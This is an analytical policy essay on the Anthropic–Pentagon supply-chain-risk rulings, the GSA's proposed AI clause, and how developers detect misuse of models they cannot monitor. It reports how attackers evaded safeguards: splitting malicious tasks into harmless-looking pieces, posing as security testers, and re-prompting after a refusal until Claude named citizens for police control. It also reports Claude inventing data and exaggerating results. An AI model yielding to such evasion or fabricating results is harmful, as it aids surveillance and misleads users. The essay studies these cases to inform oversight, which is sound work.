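The court concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. Some of the strongest evidence was the Department's own behaviour, which did not fit a sincere belief that Anthropic was a saboteur. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply essential goods, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

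The ruling set aside the Section 3252 designation and a broader order against doing business with Anthropic, but the Department could still drop Claude through ordinary procurement. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The designation in the D.C. Circuit case rested on Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The government insisted that the California decision did not affect this designation. Its lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were distinct agency actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

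Early in the case, in April, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. The court noted that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, which had built-in safeguards against uses the company considered harmful. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the burden of making the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war, and left the designation in force while the case continued.

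At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that even apart from the fear of a real-time kill switch, the Department had a concern because the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude a "fundamental black box". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, relied more on the argument about trust, warning that Anthropic might draw new red lines. Unpredictability alone would count against every developer of large language models, so the government needed that argument to explain why it had singled out Anthropic.

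On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government in case No. 26-1049. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the central holding that the Department had "ample support" for finding that the "continued integration of Claude" posed a national security risk of the kind the statute covers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority also found that Hegseth had stayed within the statute and the Constitution because balancing the risks of new technology was his responsibility.

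As long as the Department keeps using Claude, it will need new versions, and Anthropic will decide how to train them. This creates a risk whether or not Anthropic has a kill switch. Judging by the April order and the hearing, that risk is probably why Anthropic's lack of access mattered less to the D.C. Circuit than to the California court. Both courts knew that Anthropic shapes each new version. The California court wanted a specific reason to suspect the company would abuse that power, while the D.C. Circuit majority was willing to let the secretary of war judge the danger.

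The statutes also differ. Section 3252 refers to an adversary who might "subvert" a system, while Section 4713 includes the risk that someone will "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic had argued that Section 4713, too, covers only malicious and secret acts, noting that Congress had Russian and Chinese companies in mind when it passed the law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. That would be a reason to agree with the majority, so the word "not" is almost certainly missing from the summary.

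On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes a petition with four arguments. Among them, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also relies on the conflict with the California ruling.

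In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The September ruling stands for now.

### What the defence cost the usage policy

Anthropic's inability to see or control what the Department did with Claude helped it in court, but also undermines any claim that the company could police its two remaining restrictions. If the Department had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have had no prompts, scores or alerts to reveal it. The company would have had to rely on a leak, a news report or a partner willing to talk.

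This also limits what anyone can conclude from the absence of known violations. Amodei told the Department that he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. That is some evidence that the restrictions caused little trouble, since a frustrated customer would probably have complained. But a user who ignored a restriction would have had nothing to complain about, so the lack of complaints is not evidence that anyone obeyed the restrictions.

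The model's own training is the only protection that Anthropic can send onto a classified network. Claude might refuse a request it recognised as harmful, even with nobody at Anthropic watching, but the company would not learn of the refusal unless someone told it. The Department also has reason to distrust this protection, because a refusal during an operation could look like the interference that Michael warned about.

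Anthropic might have been better able to enforce its policy if it could read the risk scores. A right to read them is much easier to defend than a right to intervene, because reading them would not let Anthropic change or stop anything. It would still carry a legal risk, because Section 4713 covers extracting data from government systems as well as disrupting them, and a log of which military prompts had looked dangerous, and when, is something a foreign intelligence service would want.

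## Why do governments keep developers from seeing, and which rules require it?

Governments have sound reasons, most of which predate language models, to stop a supplier from reading what officials type into a model. Those reasons are much weaker grounds for stopping a supplier from learning that its model has failed, but US contract rules tend to treat both as access to government data. The most detailed example is a clause proposed in 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government.

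### Classified information

To see classified information in the United States, a person generally needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know that particular information for official work. The last condition excludes most of a developer's staff. An Anthropic engineer with a Top Secret clearance would still have no official reason to read an analyst's questions about a port.

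A prompt can be sensitive even if every fact in it is public, because a question reveals what the government does not know and wants to find out. Officials may also classify a collection of harmless items if together they reveal something that no single item does. A month of prompts from one intelligence unit could easily qualify.

These rules restrict who may read secret information, but an agency can often describe a model's fault without disclosing any. For example, reporting that the model drops the word "not" when it summarises long documents reveals nothing about the documents. Some descriptions are riskier, because reporting that the model mistranslates a particular dialect might reveal which country the documents concern. Someone with a clearance therefore has to check each description before it leaves the agency, and an official who is unsure whether a description is safe has little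 to gain by releasing it.

### The value of prompt logs to foreign spies

A developer that stored the prompts of all its government customers would have a record of what dozens of agencies were currently asking. A foreign intelligence service that broke in could learn which people those agencies were investigating and which weapons worried them. Other suppliers pose a similar risk. In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the State and Commerce departments. The surest protection is to keep the text from the supplier entirely.

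This is a strong argument against sending prompts to the developer, but a weaker one against sending a fault category or a monthly count. The agency or its integrator often keeps a log anyway, and using that log for safety doesn't require another copy. The State Department discovered the 2023 break-in from its own logs.

### Privacy duties toward citizens

Agencies hold tax returns, medical files and asylum claims that people had little choice but to hand over. Someone who applies for a disability benefit cannot choose which company's model summarises the application, and has not agreed to let that company's staff read it. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies disclose records about individuals. An agency that let a vendor browse such files for the vendor's own purposes would betray the applicant's trust and might break the law.

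Some of the best replies come from privacy advocates. In comments on GSA's first draft, four civil liberties organisations (CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, 2026) supported limits on access but warned that the draft's limits were broad enough to hinder routine safety measures and to stop vendors from catching and correcting systems that malfunction. Their objection deserves attention because these groups usually argue for less access to personal data. The benefit applicant is also better off if someone repairs a model that misreads medical files.

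### Who should judge a lawful operation?

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off funding for a military operation, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. A supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may be used for exercises public power without answering to the public. Several suppliers could also impose different limits on the same army. On this view, monitoring is dangerous even if the supplier cannot block any use, because a supplier that dislikes what it sees can protest, leak or withhold the next version.

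Hegseth took this position on 9 January 2026, when he directed the Department of War to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. The Department had made the same demand of Anthropic the previous autumn, and his directive extended it to other suppliers. GSA used similar wording in its March draft, after the dispute with Anthropic had become public, according to Nextgov's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks in GSA’s draft AI procurement* (2026).

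An "any lawful use" term defines what the customer may do with the model. It does not by itself prevent a developer from receiving classifier scores or fault reports, but it removes one reason to monitor use, because the developer no longer has its own list of forbidden uses to enforce.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, replied that legality is slow to test, pointing to past government programmes that ran for years, despite disputes over their legality, before courts meaningfully reviewed them. It also argued that slow human bureaucracies had limited the damage, and that AI would remove that limit. This is a good reason to want more oversight of government AI, but it does not show that a private company should provide it.

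A narrower and more persuasive reply is that a duty to report faults need not give the developer a right to approve uses. An army can tell a lorry manufacturer that the brakes fail on steep hills without revealing where it is driving or giving the manufacturer a say in the route. Similarly, an agency could tell a developer that its model confuses two types of vehicle in photographs without giving the developer any influence over targets.

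That reply works for faults in the model and for intruders whom both sides want to stop, but not for misuse that an agency's leaders have ordered. The developer could do little with a report of such misuse except object or withdraw, which is what the government wants to prevent.

### How GSA's clause changed between March and June

The proposed clause is GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA released a draft on 6 March 2026, alongside an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of long-term contracts for commercial products. After heavy criticism, it left the clause out of that update and published a rewritten, non-binding version on 17 June. GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), describes the June text as a draft for gathering feedback before GSA takes further action, which could be formal rulemaking,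 a "deviation" (an authorised departure from the standard rules) or both. The comment period closed on 3 August.

The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for AI capabilities. The June version covers contracts under which a large language model will process government data. It exempts models that are incidental to the purchase or embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. However, it would apply to all GSA contracts, not just Schedule contracts, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

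| Subject | March draft | June proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | One category, "Service Provider", for any outside company that provides, operates or licenses the system | Four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider |
| Staff access to government data | Only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents, with a log the government can see | Technical controls that prevent staff from viewing the data "during normal operations" |
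| Use of government data | No improving AI models and no informing business decisions | Similar limits, plus bans on selling the data and on transferring it to unauthorised parties |
| Suppliers' compliance | The main contractor answers for every service provider | The contractor passes the terms down or obtains a signed statement of compliance |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract |

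The main contractor is the company that signs with the government, which may be an integrator or a reseller. Passing terms down to its suppliers is called flowdown. In June, GSA wrote a separate supplementary clause for each of the four roles, so a developer with no government contract of its own could still take on obligations through the contractor. The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, including the contractor's own.

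"Eyes-off" handling is the name GSA used in March for restricting staff access. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list five controls that replaced the general standard in June:

- The system takes in data and answers without human review of the content.
- Access controls prevent staff from viewing government data.
- Encryption makes the data unreadable to staff.
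- Staff can operate, monitor and maintain the system without seeing the content.
- Audit logs record processing activity but contain no government data.

The two law firms disagree about another provision. In March, GSA barred AI systems from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Because suppliers did not have to retrain their models, the ban would have threatened filters that block prompts but not refusals that a model learns in training. Letson and colleagues list the ban among the terms that GSA kept, while Jenner & Block reports that GSA removed it. Jenner & Block is more likely to be right, because the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) object to the June text almost paragraph by paragraph over 25 pages and never mention such a ban.

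### Who has to notify whom?

The June proposal contains several notice requirements. A contracting officer is the government official who manages the contract, and CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

| Event | Who gives notice | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security incident affecting a company that handles government data | Contractor | Contracting officer, other government contacts and CISA | 72 hours after discovery, with daily updates to the contacts |
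| Known failure to comply with the clause | Contractor | Contracting officer | 72 hours |
| Planned material change, such as a new model or supplier | Contractor | Contracting officer | 30 days before the change |
| Change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes outputs less truthful | Contractor | Contracting officer | 7 days after identifying the change |
| Breach of the clause's rules on truthful and neutral AI | Contracting officer | Contractor | Before the contractor can owe the cost of removing the system; no set period |

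None of these notices has to reach the developer unless the developer is also the main contractor. The government must send only one of them, which concerns truthfulness and political neutrality, and it goes to the contractor. After a security incident, the contractor must keep logs and other evidence for law enforcement for at least 90 days.

The March draft did provide for reporting in the other direction by requiring contractors to let the government report operational concerns without classifying them as incidents. This would have been useful for minor faults, but officials did not have to report anything, and the contractor did not have to forward what it received.

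The government may also test the model with its own benchmarks, including for safety. The March draft allowed but did not require it to share the results with suppliers. The June version requires it to disclose its methods only when they are the basis for action against the contractor. An agency could therefore find a dangerous flaw in a model used by thousands of other customers without having any duty under the clause to tell the developer.

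The clause uses the definition of an incident in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. That definition covers events that endanger information or a computer system without lawful authority, events that violate the law, security rules or acceptable use policies, and imminent threats of either kind. An intruder using an official's account would clearly count, and an employee's forbidden searches probably would too. A breach of the developer's usage policy probably would not, because "acceptable use policies" in a law about federal computer security most likely means the agency's own.

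Ordinary model failures fit the definition poorly. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, complained that GSA had not defined an AI-specific incident. The seven-day notice does not fill this gap, because it covers only changes and not faults that were present from the start.

Read literally, the duty to report any known failure to comply would instead produce too many reports. The clause requires the model to be truthful, and no current language model always is. A contractor might therefore have to report, within 72 hours, every false answer it knew about, and contracting officers would soon stop reading the reports.

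### Does the clause leave room for safety monitoring?

Automated scanning appears to be allowed. The controls expressly provide for monitoring that does not expose content to staff, and a classifier that scores a prompt in memory fits that description. However, the host probably could not freely pass on the score, because GSA defines government data to include metadata, logs, anonymised data and data derived from other data. It excludes technical data only if the data contain no government information and no "government usage context". A count of the words processed would probably qualify for the exclusion, but a record that an agency's prompts had triggered a cyberattack classifier probably would not.

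The clause is less clear about whether a person may read a flagged prompt. The March draft allowed human review when it was strictly necessary to respond to an incident. The limit in the June version applied "during normal operations", and a company could argue that a suspected attack falls outside them. The company could also ask the contracting officer for express permission. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to state whether it was prohibiting human review for safety or abuse moderation.

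Whether GSA means to forbid human review would affect services that agencies can already buy, because Microsoft's standard abuse checks and Anthropic's rules for its newest models both provide for such review. If it does, a contractor would need an exemption or an older model.

According to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, the June text lets only companies in the four defined roles, which include developers, receive and process government data. The contractor may not transfer data to a company that has not accepted the applicable terms. A developer that refuses the supplementary clause therefore gives up the main route by which the contractor could lawfully send it a transcript or a score.

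Many suppliers want developers to refuse, or want GSA to drop the requirement. The Business Software Alliance argued that contractors usually cannot impose government terms on a developer. Developers sell access on standard terms and do not negotiate each government contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggested that GSA negotiate with the leading developers itself and publish a list of approved companies. That would be more practical than asking every small contractor to bargain with OpenAI, and it would give GSA and the developers a chance to discuss fault reports.

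PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents smaller technology companies, asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that do not host the model. An exemption makes sense because these developers may not know that an agency is using their model, but it would leave them with no agreed way to receive government data about a fault.

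Even a developer that accepted the terms could do little with the data it received. The clause forbids using government data to train or otherwise improve a model for other customers. If an agency's transcript revealed a new way to bypass a model's safety rules, the developer could not train on that transcript to protect its other customers. The Business Software Alliance warned that the wording might even prevent improvements to the version the government uses.

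A sanitised report, which describes a fault without the classified or sensitive content, might not solve the problem. If the report came from an agency's prompts, it could still count as anonymised or derivative data, which the government owns. The contracting officer could authorise its use in writing, but nothing in the clause leads the officer to consider safety at the developer's other customers.

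Suppliers asked GSA to loosen these limits. The Business Software Alliance wanted permission to use prompts, outputs and usage data for security and abuse prevention. It noted that the list of permitted uses does not mention security, and warned that treating routine technical data as government data could make it harder for companies to detect attacks. But the same request also covered developing and improving commercial products, the use agencies have the best reason to refuse, which made it easier to turn down than a request limited to safety would have been.

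The trade group also warned that the government's licence to use the model is "irrevocable" for the length of the contract, which might prevent a supplier from suspending a customer that misuses the model. A developer could then learn of serious misuse and still have no clear right to stop providing the service.

### White House memoranda and the defence act

GSA's clause builds on memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets procurement policy. The provisions that commenters cite mostly concern what suppliers must give agencies:

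- M-25-21 requires agencies to assess the impact of certain AI systems. Under GSA's clause, contractors would have to supply information for those assessments on request.
- M-25-22 covers buying AI. It tells agencies to state their requirements clearly and, where appropriate, to let vendors carry out their own testing.
- M-26-04 requires contracts to address the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

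None of these provisions entitles a developer to learn how its model performs in government use. The provision on vendor testing comes closest, but a vendor can test a model thoroughly without learning what happens when an agency connects the model to its own files.

Congress has made it harder to impose terms on developers through defence contracts. Section 1824 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 stops the Pentagon from requiring clauses in subcontracts for commercial products or services unless they are on an approved list in its acquisition rules. The limit takes effect only once the Pentagon publishes the list. Three Republican senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, cited the provision in a letter to GSA on 11 June, objecting that the clause made contractors liable for AI suppliers that have no direct contract with the government.

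The Business Software Alliance acknowledged that Section 1824 does not bind GSA. But defence and intelligence agencies buy heavily through GSA's contracts, and the trade group expects the law to stop those agencies from requiring contractors to pass the GSA clause down to commercial AI developers unless the clause is on the list. Civilian agencies using the same contracts could still require it, so a developer's terms might depend on which agency placed the order.

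The restriction would also apply to terms that benefit developers. If the Pentagon wanted every integrator's subcontract with a developer to include a promise to report faults, that clause would also have to be on the list. The Pentagon could avoid this by putting the reporting duty in its own contract with the integrator.

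## Which kinds of misuse go undetected when the developer cannot look?

When a developer cannot see an agency's prompts, the agency may still catch intruders and rogue employees. Misuse ordered by the agency's own leaders is much more likely to stay hidden, as are model faults that users do not recognise. How much the developer could help in each case depends on how developers detect misuse on services they can monitor.

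### How developers detect misuse

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the team that investigates misuse of Claude gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, partners that share intelligence, and public sources. Investigators then review the activity to work out what the user was doing, try to identify who was behind it, and ban the accounts involved. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigation to find and ban 832 accounts that had broken its rules on cyberattacks.

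Automated safeguards can check every exchange, but they are weaker when someone splits a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was building malware and fake login pages to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards did less well when the user spread the work over small web-development tasks in separate sessions.

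Account signals help connect such pieces. A developer that runs its own service can see how a customer pays, which internet addresses it connects from and when it is active. By comparing accounts, the developer can find people working together or one person using many names. Some evidence comes from outside the service. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group of websites had published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. It linked the network of about 70 fake news outlets to a single account.

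### The signals behind three cases

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity, which at its peak involved thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims.

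Metadata was more important in a case from February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, an ordinary request that became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

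In the third case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic searched its own service for related activity. It found an account producing Kenyan political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous public opinion.

The table shows what would happen to each signal if the same activity took place where the developer cannot look.

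| What exposed the misuse | Commercial cloud with zero operator access | Air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, sustained requests (espionage) | The host can measure them | The agency or integrator can find them in its logs |
| Payments, internet addresses and timing (distillation) | Each host holds the part that concerns its own customers | Mostly absent, although staff logins may identify users better |
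| A tip from another company (Kenya) | The developer can receive it but has no records to search | Secrecy rules would probably stop it from reaching the developer |
| Investigators reading conversations (all three) | Impossible for the host's and developer's staff, unless an exception applies | Possible only for cleared people with access to the logs |

On a commercial cloud, the host would have most of the signals instead of the developer. This matters most for distillation, because the networks behind it spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and several outside clouds. A host that saw one-fifth of the traffic might notice nothing unusual.

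An air-gapped network hides signs of misuse from the developer, but it also prevents some misuse. A stranger cannot open an account there, and a user cannot attack a target on the internet. An insider could still use the model to attack other machines on the same network, and the agency's security staff would have to detect the attack.

### What developers miss even when they can look

A developer sees only the part of a project that passes through its model. Anthropic reports that a consultant in Mali used one ordinary Claude subscription to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can write a dossier on any phone number. Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes the dossiers at the consultant's request. Anthropic banned the account, but the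 ban did not affect the finished platform, which runs on the customer's computers with a different model.

OpenAI found a similar limit. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the status report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, alongside memes attacking Takaichi.

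The second request was for routine editing, and it was revealing only because investigators could read the report and compare it with the earlier request. A record of scores might have shown one refusal and, two weeks later, some harmless editing.

### Why scores alone do not detect misuse

In this invented example, a government service handles 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 10 are misuse. A classifier catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other prompts.

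| | Misuse | Legitimate use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 998,990 | about 998,990 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts are misuse. The classifier is accurate by most standards, but legitimate prompts outnumber misuse by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate makes nearly all flags false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one legitimate prompt in 105,000.

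Someone has to read the flagged text to find the nine or ten real cases. At five minutes per flagged item, this would take about 84 hours a day, or the full-time work of ten or eleven people. Another AI model could dismiss many of the false alarms first, as on Azure, but that model would also need access to the text.

Grouping the flags by account sometimes helps a great deal. Suppose the million prompts come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and all ten bad prompts come from one account. That account would collect nine or ten flags, while the others would average 0.1 each. Anyone with the scores could identify it without reading any of the text.

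This works only if the false alarms fall at random. In government they probably would not, because offices whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as a team that defends military networks, would top the list every week. An employee who misused the model there would be hard to distinguish from colleagues without reading the text or getting help from someone who knew the office's work. Anthropic would have the same difficulty even with access to Claude Gov's risk scores.

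### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025 Microsoft investigated a government customer without opening any of the customer's data. The case was more about stored files than prompts, but it shows what a supplier can learn from its own business records.

In early 2025, employees and the press raised concerns that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. In a statement on 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence of such harm or of any breach of its terms. It also acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it could not see the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

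On 6 August, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, made much more specific allegations. It reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that by July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, although the reporters could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza.

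Microsoft replied that it had never known about the surveillance. The Israeli military said Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data.

Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers examined business records such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that these records supported parts of the Guardian's account and included evidence that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

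Microsoft presumably had most of the storage records in May, when its first review found nothing wrong. The difference in August was that someone had told it which customer, country and kind of data to look for.

Some Microsoft staff may have known more than headquarters. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed the purpose, because the unit had told them it was running out of server space for audio files. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the subsidiary's general manager had left after an internal investigation into its work with the ministry. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reported that the investigation examined whether local employees had fully informed the company's leaders.

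Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists changes that seem to address this problem. Microsoft is strengthening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts and reviewing how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a new channel. These measures rely on people who work with the customer to raise problems, because Microsoft still promises not to read the customer's content in investigations like this one.

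An Israeli security official said the shutdown did not damage the military's operational capabilities, according to an Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek. The military has hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of them. Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

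The investigation also did not establish what the files contained. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* reports that nobody examined them. The digital rights group EFF complained that Microsoft had not fully disclosed its findings or said exactly which services it had suspended.

Microsoft was in a position like that of a cloud host that runs a language model and promises not to read the prompts. Such a host also has bills, emails and account records, and it can suspend the customer. A developer whose model runs on someone else's cloud is worse off, because the host holds those records and that power. On an air-gapped network, the developer may not even learn how much the agency uses the model.

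Stored recordings are also easier to notice than prompts. An archive of 11,500 terabytes takes up space month after month, and few customers need that much audio. A request to summarise an intercepted phone call, however, may cost the same as a request to summarise a meeting. Language models are easier to monitor in one respect, because a classifier can score each prompt as it arrives. Microsoft did not describe any comparable check on the stored files.

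### The case for leaving detection to the agency

Developers heavily police their commercial services, partly because almost anyone can open an account, often under a false name. A government agency, by contrast, checks its users' backgrounds before giving them access to sensitive systems, and it can dismiss them or refer them for prosecution. Its users also usually sign in under their own names. Many of the schemes in the developers' threat reports, such as romance scams and networks of fake customers, would make little sense on an agency's internal system.

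Vetting also makes a supplier's monitoring less efficient. If vetting reduced misuse in the earlier illustration from ten prompts a day to one, the same classifier would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. The developer's staff would have to read roughly a thousand legitimate government prompts to find each real case, which would mean a large loss of privacy and secrecy.

During the dispute with Anthropic, Pentagon officials made the related argument to Axios that the military could not work with a supplier it had to argue with over individual uses, before or after the fact. But one person familiar with the companies' negotiations called oversight of how the military had used a model, and systems for deploying it safely, "the whole game". Somebody has to do this work, even if it should not be the supplier.

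### Intruders and rogue employees

The argument for relying on the agency is strongest for misuse by individuals, because its security staff have good reason to investigate it. If they don't, the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with a legal right to its records, can. Congress is too distant to detect individual cases but can ask how many there have been.

The National Security Agency (NSA) shows how well this can work. In 2013 its inspector general told a senator about 12 confirmed cases in the previous decade in which people had deliberately misused surveillance systems, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. An audit exposed one man who had searched for a former girlfriend's e-mail addresses on his first day with access. But some cases came to light only because the employees confessed, so others may have gone undetected.

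Stolen credentials are harder for an agency to handle alone. Anthropic found criminals and political hackers using other customers' API keys, the secret codes that let software connect to a model, so their traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. One hacker ran a campaign against European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. An agency whose key was stolen might see only a trusted program making more requests than usual, while a developer might recognise the intruder's methods from attacks on other customers.

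The developer can share much of that knowledge without seeing any government data. Anthropic already gives authorities technical details of some attacks, such as internet addresses and malware names, and an agency can search its own logs for them. This would not help against a method the developer had never seen.

### Faults in the model

Faults in a model are harder for government overseers to detect, because security staff look for suspicious people, and a false statement in a fluent summary triggers no alarm. An inspector general could audit a sample of the model's work, but probably months after officials had relied on it. Congress would usually hear about a fault only after it had caused visible harm.

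The 2025 espionage campaign included faults of this kind. According to Anthropic, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check every result. Anthropic could describe these faults because its investigators could see what had happened. An analyst given an invented fact in an intelligence summary would discover it only by checking the original documents, and might then correct the summary without telling anyone.

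Developers can find many faults through their own tests and other customers' complaints. They are most likely to miss faults that appear only in government work. Claude Gov's extra training, for example, could cause errors that never occur in the commercial version. An agency's files and software could also cause failures that no commercial customer would encounter. Only the agency's users are likely to notice these faults.

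### Misuse ordered by an agency's leaders

Vetting checks an employee's identity and whether the agency can trust them with secrets, but not whether their orders are lawful. Anthropic found that the operators were aligned with a state in nearly all the surveillance cases in its 2026 report. They included a Chinese city's cyber police and a local state security bureau that had written a manual on using AI. These users were probably vetted officials doing authorised work, and Anthropic could catch them because they used its commercial service. It could not have seen what they were doing if their government had run the model on a closed network.

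The United States has stronger independent oversight than the governments in those cases, but much of it depends on people whom the executive branch can restrict or remove. An agency's leaders control its logs, and its security staff report to them. Inspectors general are more independent, but the secretary of defence can stop the department's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive operations, although Congress must be notified. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

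Congress can demand documents and cut off funding, and its intelligence committees receive secret briefings. But the committees depend heavily on what the agencies tell them, and they do not always stop the programmes they know about. They knew about the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records for years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

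A developer that could read the prompts might still be unable to tell a lawful search from an unlawful one, because the two can use identical words and the developer would not know whether a judge had approved a warrant. But it might notice the scale of a programme, such as an agency asking a model to profile millions of citizens. That would be a good reason to ask questions, but not proof of a crime.

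On a closed network, the model might refuse an abusive request, but officials could keep trying. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. Anthropic could see the exchange, so it could study the failure and improve its safeguards.

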